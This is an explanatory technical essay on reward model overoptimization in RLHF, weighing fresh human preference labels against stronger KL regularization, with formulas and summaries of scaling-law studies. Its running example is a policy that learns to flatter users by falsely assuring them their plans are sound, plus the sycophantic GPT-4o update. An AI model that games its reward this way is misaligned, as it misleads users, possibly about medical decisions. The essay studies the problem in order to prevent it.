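# When an AI developer should collect fresh human preferences and when it should regularize harder

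## The choice and the terms needed to state it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and the developer trains the language model to write answers that score well. The score is only an estimate from a limited number of comparisons, and past some point, further training to raise it makes the language model worse. The developer can then regularize harder, which means limiting how far training changes the model, or pay people for new comparisons.

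Suppose a developer has 20,000 comparisons. Training has run for several days, and the average score is still rising. Colleagues who read answers side by side suspect that quality is falling, because they preferred the older model's answer in 58 of 100 pairs. That is weak evidence, since chance alone would put the count between 40 and 60 about 95% of the time. They have also noticed that about 30% of answers now assure users that their plan is sound, whether or not it is, up from about 0.1% before training.

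### From comparisons to a trained model

The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard process into four stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a general language model on example answers to produce the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A policy is a language model treated as a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every response $y$ to a prompt $x$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the formulas for the other stages.

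The developer next samples two responses to the same prompt from the reference policy, $y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$, and a person marks the better one. That mark is a preference label, or comparison. The winner is $y_w$ and the loser is $y_l$. Because the judgment is relative, the label can be useful even when both responses are wrong, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

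Then comes the reward model, the second model that gives each response a score. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point means winning 73% of the time, and a lead of two points 88%. Only differences count, Lambert notes, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$. The developer adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing

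$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A comparison adds 0.13 to this loss when the winner scores two points higher than the loser, and 2.13 when the winner scores two points lower.

In the last stage the developer trains the policy to earn a high score without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

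The KL divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Some developers instead fix a KL budget, the largest divergence that training may reach. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

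This objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponential is what makes small scoring errors expensive. Say the reward model scores a reassuring answer 0.6 points above a plain one, which amounts to predicting that people prefer it 65% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ the solution multiplies the odds of a reassuring answer by $e^6$, about 400, and one answer in a thousand becomes nearly 30%. With $\beta = 0.2$ the share is 2%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that policy optimization can magnify errors that look minor when the developer fits the reward model.

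Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, merges the last two stages. Write $h_\pi(x,y)$ for the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a response, $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Rearranging the exact solution then expresses the reward through the policy, $r(x,y) = \beta\, h_\pi(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the developer can train the policy on the comparisons directly:

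$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\pi(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

DPO has no separate reward model, but the log-ratio acts as an implicit one, and $\beta$ still ties the policy to its starting point. Developers who use DPO therefore face much the same choice, especially if they collect the comparisons beforehand and keep them fixed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers typically do this because human feedback is costly and slow.

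### Why the score and the quality part ways

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave the problem its usual name and a way to study it. The paper distinguishes the proxy reward, which is the learned reward model's score, from the gold reward, which is the true preference that the score is meant to represent. Gold reward is expensive to measure, so experiments usually substitute a larger reward model for human judgments. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. The developer with 20,000 comparisons suspects that training has reached this stage.

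Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones. Lambert explains that an overoptimized policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the scores no longer track what users want. This can happen for two reasons, which call for different remedies.

One is that the labels say too little about what the policy now writes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat overoptimization this way, as a consequence of distribution shift: the developer fits the reward model to responses from the reference policy, and training then moves the policy to different ones. The relevant idea is coverage, meaning how well the labeled responses represent the responses a given policy would produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance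 of Online Data*, state the strictest version as a bound on the ratio

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that supplied the labeled responses. A small $C$ means good coverage. If the developer's reassuring answers count as a single kind of response, their ratio is 30% over 0.1%, or 300. The 20,000 comparisons contain 40,000 responses, of which only about 40 are reassuring. The reward model's opinion on nearly a third of current output rests on those 40.

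The other reason is that people may have labeled plenty of reassuring answers and liked them. The reward model then predicts their preference correctly, but that preference is a poor guide to whether the advice was good. More labels from the same people would repeat the mistake. Lambert describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. This may be an example, since preference data that gives too much weight to supportive answers can reinforce such behavior.

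### Holding back, or asking again

Regularization is any penalty or limit that keeps the policy close to the reference policy. The KL penalty is the standard form, and Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use it as of 2026. This penalty is largest when the policy puts substantial probability on responses that the reference policy would rarely produce, and it applies whether or not the change is an improvement.

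Pessimism is more selective, using a low estimate of a response's reward where the labels leave its quality uncertain, for instance by subtracting a margin that grows with the uncertainty. If the reassuring answer's 0.6-point advantage could be off by 0.8 points, its pessimistic score falls 0.2 points below the plain answer's, and training stops favoring it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe this as discounting actions that are less represented in the data. They prove that a policy trained on the unadjusted estimate can fail under conditions in which a pessimistic one succeeds.

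The developer's existing comparisons are offline labels, meaning that they come from a fixed, earlier dataset. Fresh labels are those the developer collects after training has begun, in response to how the policy has changed. Fresh labels that compare the current policy's own outputs are on-policy. Lambert warns that practitioners use "on-policy" loosely for data from the same family of models, not strictly from the latest version. The term "online" is even more misleading. Song and colleagues apply it to methods that sample new responses during training and score them with a reward model fit once to old comparisons. These methods collect no fresh labels, because no person looks at the new responses.

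With these terms the developer's options come to six.

| Option | What the developer does | What it mainly spends |
|---|---|---|
| Stop earlier or penalize more | Ends training at a smaller KL divergence, or raises $\beta$ | Forgone improvement, since good changes stop along with bad ones |
| Score pessimistically | Lowers scores where the labels leave them uncertain | Compute to estimate the uncertainty; forgone improvement on good but unfamiliar answers |
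| Reweight old labels | Refits the reward model, counting most the comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce | Compute |
| Buy more labels of the old kind | Adds comparisons of reference-policy responses | Money and weeks |
| Buy labels on current outputs | Adds comparisons of what the policy writes now | Money and weeks, during which training waits or the labels go stale |
| Buy selected labels | Picks the comparisons expected to teach the most | Money and weeks; compute to generate and rank candidates |

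Reweighting needs a formula. Ackermann and colleagues multiply each old comparison's contribution to the loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

which makes the old dataset stand in for one drawn from the current policy. They offer it as an alternative to asking people about new responses, which they call costly and time-consuming. The catch is visible in the developer's numbers. About 40 comparisons set a reassuring answer against a plain one. Each gets a weight of about 210, while an ordinary comparison gets about 0.5. Those 40 comparisons would then carry some 46% of the total weight, and a few careless labels among them could swing the result.

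Collecting 1,000 comparisons of current outputs would add about 420 that set a reassuring answer against a plain one, while another 20,000 comparisons of the old kind would add only about 40. Labels of the old kind still improve the reward model on ordinary answers, but they are a poor way to learn about this habit. A developer can also use active selection, which means choosing which pairs to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives one rule, which is to ask about pairs whose rewards are nearly tied, because their outcomes are hardest to predict.

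Prices for fresh preferences vary too much for a single figure to be useful, but the delay is easy to underestimate. A developer can raise $\beta$ the same day, whereas Lambert describes a typical data contract as running six weeks with weekly deliveries, and buyers must book labelers for mathematics or coding weeks ahead.

### Gain per dollar, and the error nobody sees

Part of the choice is economic. The developer compares how much each option raises average gold reward per dollar, with forgone improvement and delay included in the cost. If 1,000 labels would raise average quality slightly and a larger $\beta$ would raise it by the same amount for free, the developer should increase $\beta$ instead of buying the labels.

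For safety, a developer needs to know how much harm an undetected error could do, and average gold reward can hide this. Wrongly reassuring a user about a holiday plan does little harm, but wrongly reassuring one about a plan to stop taking a prescribed drug could kill them. If only one prompt in ten thousand concerns such a plan, these errors barely change the average. Two developers with identical training curves might therefore reasonably choose differently if one runs a travel site and the other a medical service. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) predicts that long-running agents will make overoptimization worse, with potentially catastrophic outcomes.

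The options differ most in how well they help the developer detect faults. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the habit from nearly 30% of answers to 2%. Users would welcome that, but the reward model still scores reassurance too highly, and the developer has learned nothing about why. The habit is also harder to notice, since a reader of 100 answers would see about two cases instead of thirty. Stopping earlier, pessimism and reweighting all use existing labels. Only fresh labels, or some other human check of current outputs, can reveal a fault that the old labels did not cover. The developer can buy an audit batch, a small set of fresh labels that measures the reward model's accuracy. But an audit catches only what someone asks about or notices. Expert testers did flag that the sycophantic GPT-4o update "felt off", according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, but no deployment evaluation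 tracked sycophancy.

### Using several options together

The developer can combine these options because they act on different parts of the pipeline. Buying comparisons changes the data, reweighting changes how the reward model fits the data, pessimism changes the score, and the penalty changes how strongly the policy is optimized for the score. Aouad and colleagues ask how large a KL budget a given number of comparisons can support, which makes the budget and the number of comparisons a joint decision. The scaling laws for overoptimization are relevant to how much each extra comparison increases that budget.

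Developers already mix the options over time in production training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that they rarely run the pipeline only once and keep updating preference data and reward models. A round is one cycle of collecting labels, retraining the reward model and retraining the policy. Kim and colleagues argue that, with large enough batches, each on-policy round improves coverage and so makes the next batch more informative. The penalty stays in place throughout, but Lambert notes that the reference model can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning, so the developer may measure the penalty from a newer starting point.

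A developer who wants to find out whether people really want the reassurance does better to label the suspect model's outputs before tightening the penalty. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that labels on current outputs can expose only what the policy actually produces. With the present policy, a thousand on-policy comparisons would include 420 that set a reassuring answer against a plain one. If the developer first doubles $\beta$ and retrains, they will include about 39.

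## How far a fixed set of labels can be optimized against

A developer with 20,000 comparisons wants to know how far training can go before gold reward starts to fall, and how much further it could go with more labels. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements, using a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human labelers. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. Then they optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

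They optimized in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and they ran nearly all of it without a KL penalty. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy alone: the developer draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence depends only on $n$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Keeping the best of 1,000 responses costs about 5.9 nats, and keeping the best of 60,000 about 10.

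### Where gold reward peaks

Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and $R$ for the gain in gold reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their measurements:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that they estimated separately for each method. This $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. They found both formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-n formula, which they chose on data up to $n = 1{,}000$, correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right for very small $d$, where its slope is infinite.

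Each peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) At four times the peak's KL divergence, the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, so

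$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

As an invented example for best-of-n, suppose $\alpha = 1$ and new labels lower $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15. The peak then moves from 6.25 to 11.1 nats, so the new labels allow a larger KL budget.

| KL divergence | Gold gain with the old labels | Gold gain with the new labels added |
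|---|---|---|
| 6.25 nats | 1.25 (peak) | 1.56 |
| 11.1 nats | 1.11 | 1.67 (peak) |

Adding the labels without changing the budget achieves three quarters of the available improvement, whereas loosening the budget without new labels makes the model worse. Getting the last quarter by this method requires raising the budget from 6.25 to 11.1 nats, which increases the number of responses per prompt from about 1,400 to about 182,000.

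The reinforcement learning peak is much harder to predict because it depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41. A developer who underestimates $\beta$ by an eighth could therefore set a KL budget twice as large as it should be. The formula helps explain a training run, but using it to choose a stopping point is risky unless the developer also measures gold reward during training.

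*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) argues that under best-of-n the true reward can change direction at most once as $n$ grows. That is safe to assume only if the true reward also changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. If a reward model overrates one bad habit among its top tenth of responses but ranks the top thousandth well, the true reward could dip and then recover as $n$ grows. For a developer who measures the true reward, stopping at the first clear downturn is still the sensible default, because the reward may never recover.

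Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. Their gold reward was the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human one. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and when the KL budget was loose, it often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement learning formula fit these results well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than its exact form.

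### Noise and unfamiliar responses

Gao and colleagues connect the two constants with two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Selecting responses with high scores then partly selects for lucky noise, and a response with proxy score $s$ has an expected gold reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

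If the noise varies as much as the gold reward does, a response that scores two points above average on the proxy is expected to be only one point above average in gold reward. Gold reward keeps rising under this kind of error, but half as fast as the proxy. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ to selecting on noise.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of $\beta$, the coefficient that produces the downturn, to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. If longer answers are better throughout the labeled data, the reward model may learn that length is always good, and optimization will then push length past the point where it helps. The developer's reassuring answers, which are rare in the labels but common in current output, could be another example.

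This division depends on extreme errors being rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are fairly common. A very high score then most likely comes from one huge error, and the paper proves that in many such cases true utility falls to zero in the limit of optimization. Noise alone can therefore undo the gains if a few responses are misjudged badly enough.

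### What Gao and colleagues found about the number of labels

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely did better than guessing. Guessing gives an average loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons reduced it only to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684 and left gold reward unchanged. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons took the same amount of training, but it reduced the loss to 0.655 and raised gold reward substantially. A developer with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons therefore needs to collect more labels rather than train longer on the ones it has.

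Above the threshold, more comparisons led to higher gold reward and less overoptimization. But Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change with the number of comparisons, and called the pattern "not as cleanly described" as the one for reward model size. We therefore don't know how many more comparisons it would take to lower $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15, as in the example above.

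Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence when trained against the same reward model. This suggests that the safe budget depends mainly on the reward model and its data, though the comparison covers only two policy sizes.

### A ceiling set by labels and KL budget together

Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing rule in September 2026. Their model has a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ ($\sigma$ no longer denotes the logistic function). Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The developer has labels for $M$ pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. The trained policy uses these labels to pick one relevant response, and its KL divergence from the reference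 policy can be at most $K$.

The reference policy knows nothing about rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. Aouad and colleagues prove that the trained policy's expected gain over it, $\Delta$, satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain twice. For the KL budget, it uses a general inequality that limits how far an average can move when the KL divergence between two distributions is small. For every $t > 0$,

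$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

and the tightest choice, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. In other words, raising the average of a normal distribution by $\Delta$ costs at least $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats.

The part of the bound that depends on the labels comes from counting responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The labels give no information about other responses, so the best estimate of their reward is still $\mu$. Even with the exact rewards of the labeled responses, a policy could do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ on average. The extra 1 inside the logarithm accounts for the option of choosing an average response instead.

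This ceiling holds however the developer fits the reward model, even with noisy Bradley-Terry labels. To show that a policy can get reasonably close, Aouad and colleagues take $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair. With 100,000 comparisons, that ranks 447 responses. For large $K$ and $M$, they can guarantee a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$, which is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling.

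### Testing the rule

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so more labels meant more prompts, from 2 up to 1,000. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-$n$ for many values of $n$, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached.

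That peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, $M$. For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, against 80% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$. Because $a$ and $b$ were free to vary, the fit tests only the shape of the rule, not the size of the ceiling. Results were similar when exponential tilting replaced best-of-n. Exponential tilting reweights the 8,192 responses using the formula for the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective.

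The evidence for the square root is less clear. With noise-free labels, plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, and statistical tests could not distinguish its fit from that of $\sqrt{\log M}$. The tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues also ran the two smaller proxies with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noise-free ones. In those runs, $\log M$ fit slightly better at 0.6 billion parameters (95.4% against 95.1%), and $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit slightly better at 1.7 billion (96.3% against 95.7%). The range of 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract covers only the noise-free runs, although real labels are noisy.

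For most label purchases, the difference between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ hardly matters. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add 30% of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 under $\sqrt{\log M}$, and 37% under $\log M$.

The shape does matter for extrapolating much further, and it depends on how common outstanding responses are. The best of $N$ draws grows like $\sqrt{\log N}$ for a normal distribution but like $\log N$ for one with a longer, exponential tail. Aouad and colleagues looked at the gold scores for four prompts and found that none was quite normal and all were skewed toward unusually bad responses.

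### The exchange rate between labels and nats

The ceiling depends on the smaller of the budget $K$ and $\log(1 + 2pM)$. Suppose the developer's 20,000 comparisons have $p = 0.01$, so that about 400 labeled responses are relevant to a typical prompt. Then $\log(1 + 2pM)$ is about 6 nats. With a budget of 4 nats, the ceiling is $2.8\sigma$, and more labels cannot raise it, but loosening the budget to 6 nats raises it to $3.5\sigma$. Once the budget exceeds 6 nats, only more labels can raise the ceiling.

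This ceiling assumes that the developer extracts all the information in the labels. Real reward models extract less, so new labels can still improve the result when $K$ is the smaller term, as they did at 6.25 nats in the earlier example. When the budget is loosened past what the labels support, the gain levels off in the theory, but Gao and colleagues measured a decline.

The two terms balance when $K = \log(1 + 2pM)$. Multiplying the labels by ten therefore justifies about $\log 10 = 2.3$ more nats, and doubling them justifies 0.7 more. In best-of-n, sampling ten times as many candidates also adds about 2.3 nats, so a developer with ten times the labels can choose among ten times as many responses. In the construction that comes with a guarantee, $M$ appears under a square root, so ten times the labels justifies only 1.15 more nats.

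How much does going from 10,000 labels to 100,000 raise the ceiling? The shorthand $\sqrt{\log M}$ gives a ratio of $\sqrt{11.5/9.2} = 1.12$, or 12% more. The full bound depends on $p$:

| Share of labeled responses relevant to a prompt, $p$ | KL budget the labels support | Ceiling on the gain | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 → 12.2 nats | 4.45σ → 4.94σ | 11% |
| 0.01 | 5.3 → 7.6 nats | 3.26σ → 3.90σ | 20% |
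| 0.001 | 3.0 → 5.3 nats | 2.47σ → 3.26σ | 32% |

The step of about 2.3 nats is nearly the same in every row, but the starting point varies widely. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. Taken literally, it was zero in the experiment because none of the test responses had a label, yet the reward models still worked. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a rough stand-in for how well labels on some prompts carry over to others. A developer can therefore use the rule to decide how much to loosen a budget that already works, but not to set the first budget.

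In the earlier example, moving the best-of-n peak from 6.25 nats to 11.1, an increase of 4.9 nats, would require about 130 times as many labels at this rate, or 2.6 million comparisons instead of 20,000. An extra 1,000 comparisons of the old kind would support only 0.05 nats more.

### Where the rule may not carry over

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so a developer should not simply add 2.3 nats to the limit on a reinforcement learning run. Best-of-n and tilting also choose only among responses that the reference policy has already produced. A habit that appears in one response in 100,000 would be missing from most pools of 8,192 responses, but reinforcement learning can make it common.

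Training a policy for too long can also erase the benefit of labels that looked valuable on a fixed test. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies with judges, which are language models that name the better of two stories. A 32-billion-parameter gold model had labeled about 21,800 pairs for training the judges. With one 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's gold rating (an Elo score computed from pairwise wins) peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. At that later step, a policy trained with an untrained version of the judge scored 542, so the advantage the labels had given at the peak was gone.

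Accuracy on fixed pairs also did not identify the best judge. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size, but judges that answered immediately produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. Even so, a developer who buys labels and sees the reward model's test accuracy rise cannot assume that the policy will improve too.

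All of these experiments use a model in place of human labelers. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since it leaves out any gap between what people mark as better and what they want. Evidence from human votes is mixed. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models on up to 15 million pairs ranked by votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. More data steadily improved the models' ability to spot planted errors and irrelevant answers, but did not steadily improve their results on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of those tests reward style, such as length, to which their models became less sensitive with scale. The votes and the tests came from different people, so more labels from a product's own users could still help, but a developer should not count millions of strangers' votes as if they were those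 users' labels.

Aouad and colleagues' model also leaves out disastrous outcomes. A randomly chosen relevant response earns $\mu$, the same as the reference policy, so a policy trained on worthless labels does no worse than the reference policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a related model in which most possible outcomes are far worse than the present situation. There, a highly capable agent that maximizes a poorly informed reward function does much worse than one that acts at random. They prove that making such an agent safe through its objective alone would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. One comparison supplies at most one bit, so the developer's dataset supplies at most 20,000 bits. In their model, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still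 produces valuable outcomes. This is a reason to stay well below the budget the exchange rate suggests when an agent's mistakes could be irreversible.

The theorem also assumes that the developer chose the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards. The 20,000 comparisons of reference-policy responses meet this assumption, but labels on the current policy's outputs do not, because earlier labels have already shaped that policy. Each label can provide more information when earlier answers guide the choice of later questions. With 100,000 comparisons, a developer who compares every pair can rank 447 responses. A sorting algorithm, which picks each comparison based on previous results, could rank more than 7,000 if the labels had no noise. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work, and their rule does not bound the gain from it. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari,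 Chute and colleagues, 2026) suggests how large that gain could be. In its experiments, which also used simulated labels, updating the policy continually and choosing comparisons by the reward model's uncertainty matched offline training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000.

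## What a stronger KL penalty does and does not prevent

A developer who suspects overoptimization can raise the penalty coefficient $\beta$ without buying more labels. (From here on, $\beta$ again means this coefficient, not the constant that Gao and colleagues fitted.) The optimal policy still weights each response's reference probability by $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$. Suppose users who describe a plan can get three kinds of answer: a plain one, a careful one that points out the main risk, and a reassuring one. The reward model scores the first two correctly and the third far too high.

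| Answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Reference policy | Optimal policy, β = 0.1 | Optimal policy, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 89.9% | 27.2% | 65.8% |
| Careful | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10.0% | 60.7% | 32.8% |
| Reassuring | 0.6 | −1 | 0.1% | 12.2% | 1.5% |
| *Average gold reward* | | | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.084 |

Doubling $\beta$ removes most of the reassuring answers and nearly half of the careful ones, and it raises average gold reward. The formula contains only proxy rewards and reference probabilities, so a mistaken score has the same effect as a correct one. If reassurance really were worth 0.6, the same change would lower average gold reward from 0.26 to 0.11.

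*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage a faulty proxy can do but does not repair the proxy. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, make the same point with a bound. The KL term is identical whether the developer evaluates a policy with the proxy or the gold reward, so it cancels, and only the average scoring error remains. With $\mu$ as the distribution of labeled responses and $r^*$ as the gold reward,

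$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_\phi - r^*]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\pi/\mu)^2\big]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r_\phi - r^*)^2\big]}$$

The last factor is the reward model's typical error on the kind of responses that people labeled. The factor before it depends on coverage and measures how much training can magnify that error. In the earlier example with only plain and reassuring answers, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the coverage factor from about 9 to 1.2.

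However, KL divergence is only a rough guide to where the scoring errors are. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the responses generated during training by whether they contained any token that was implausible given the reward model's training data. They then compared these responses with the initial model's. The proxy agreed with the gold model 75.9% of the time when the response had no such tokens, but only 58.1% of the time when it had at least one. A KL penalty discourages movement within the region that data covers well, as well as out of it, which is why Dai and colleagues consider its strength hard to set.

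### Penalizing or stopping early

Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths on a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and found that gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, but an unpenalized run had the same gold reward when it reached that divergence. They therefore described the penalty's effect as similar to early stopping. At equal KL divergence, however, the penalized runs had higher proxy rewards, which made the proxy a more misleading guide to quality.

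If this holds generally, a developer can save checkpoints from one unpenalized run instead of training several times with different values of $\beta$. The developer still has to measure gold reward to some extent to choose a checkpoint, just as they would to choose $\beta$.

Gao and colleagues warned that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". They used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that already limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. That limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why. Lambert contradicts their main finding, stating that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though reaching that distance may take more training steps.

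Newer experiments mostly support Lambert's view that the penalty does more than stop training early. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the results. They applied early stopping to every run, based on the win rate during training, and tuned the strength of each regularizer. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won against a fixed set of answers.

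| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Early stopping only | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Early stopping and KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Early stopping and gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

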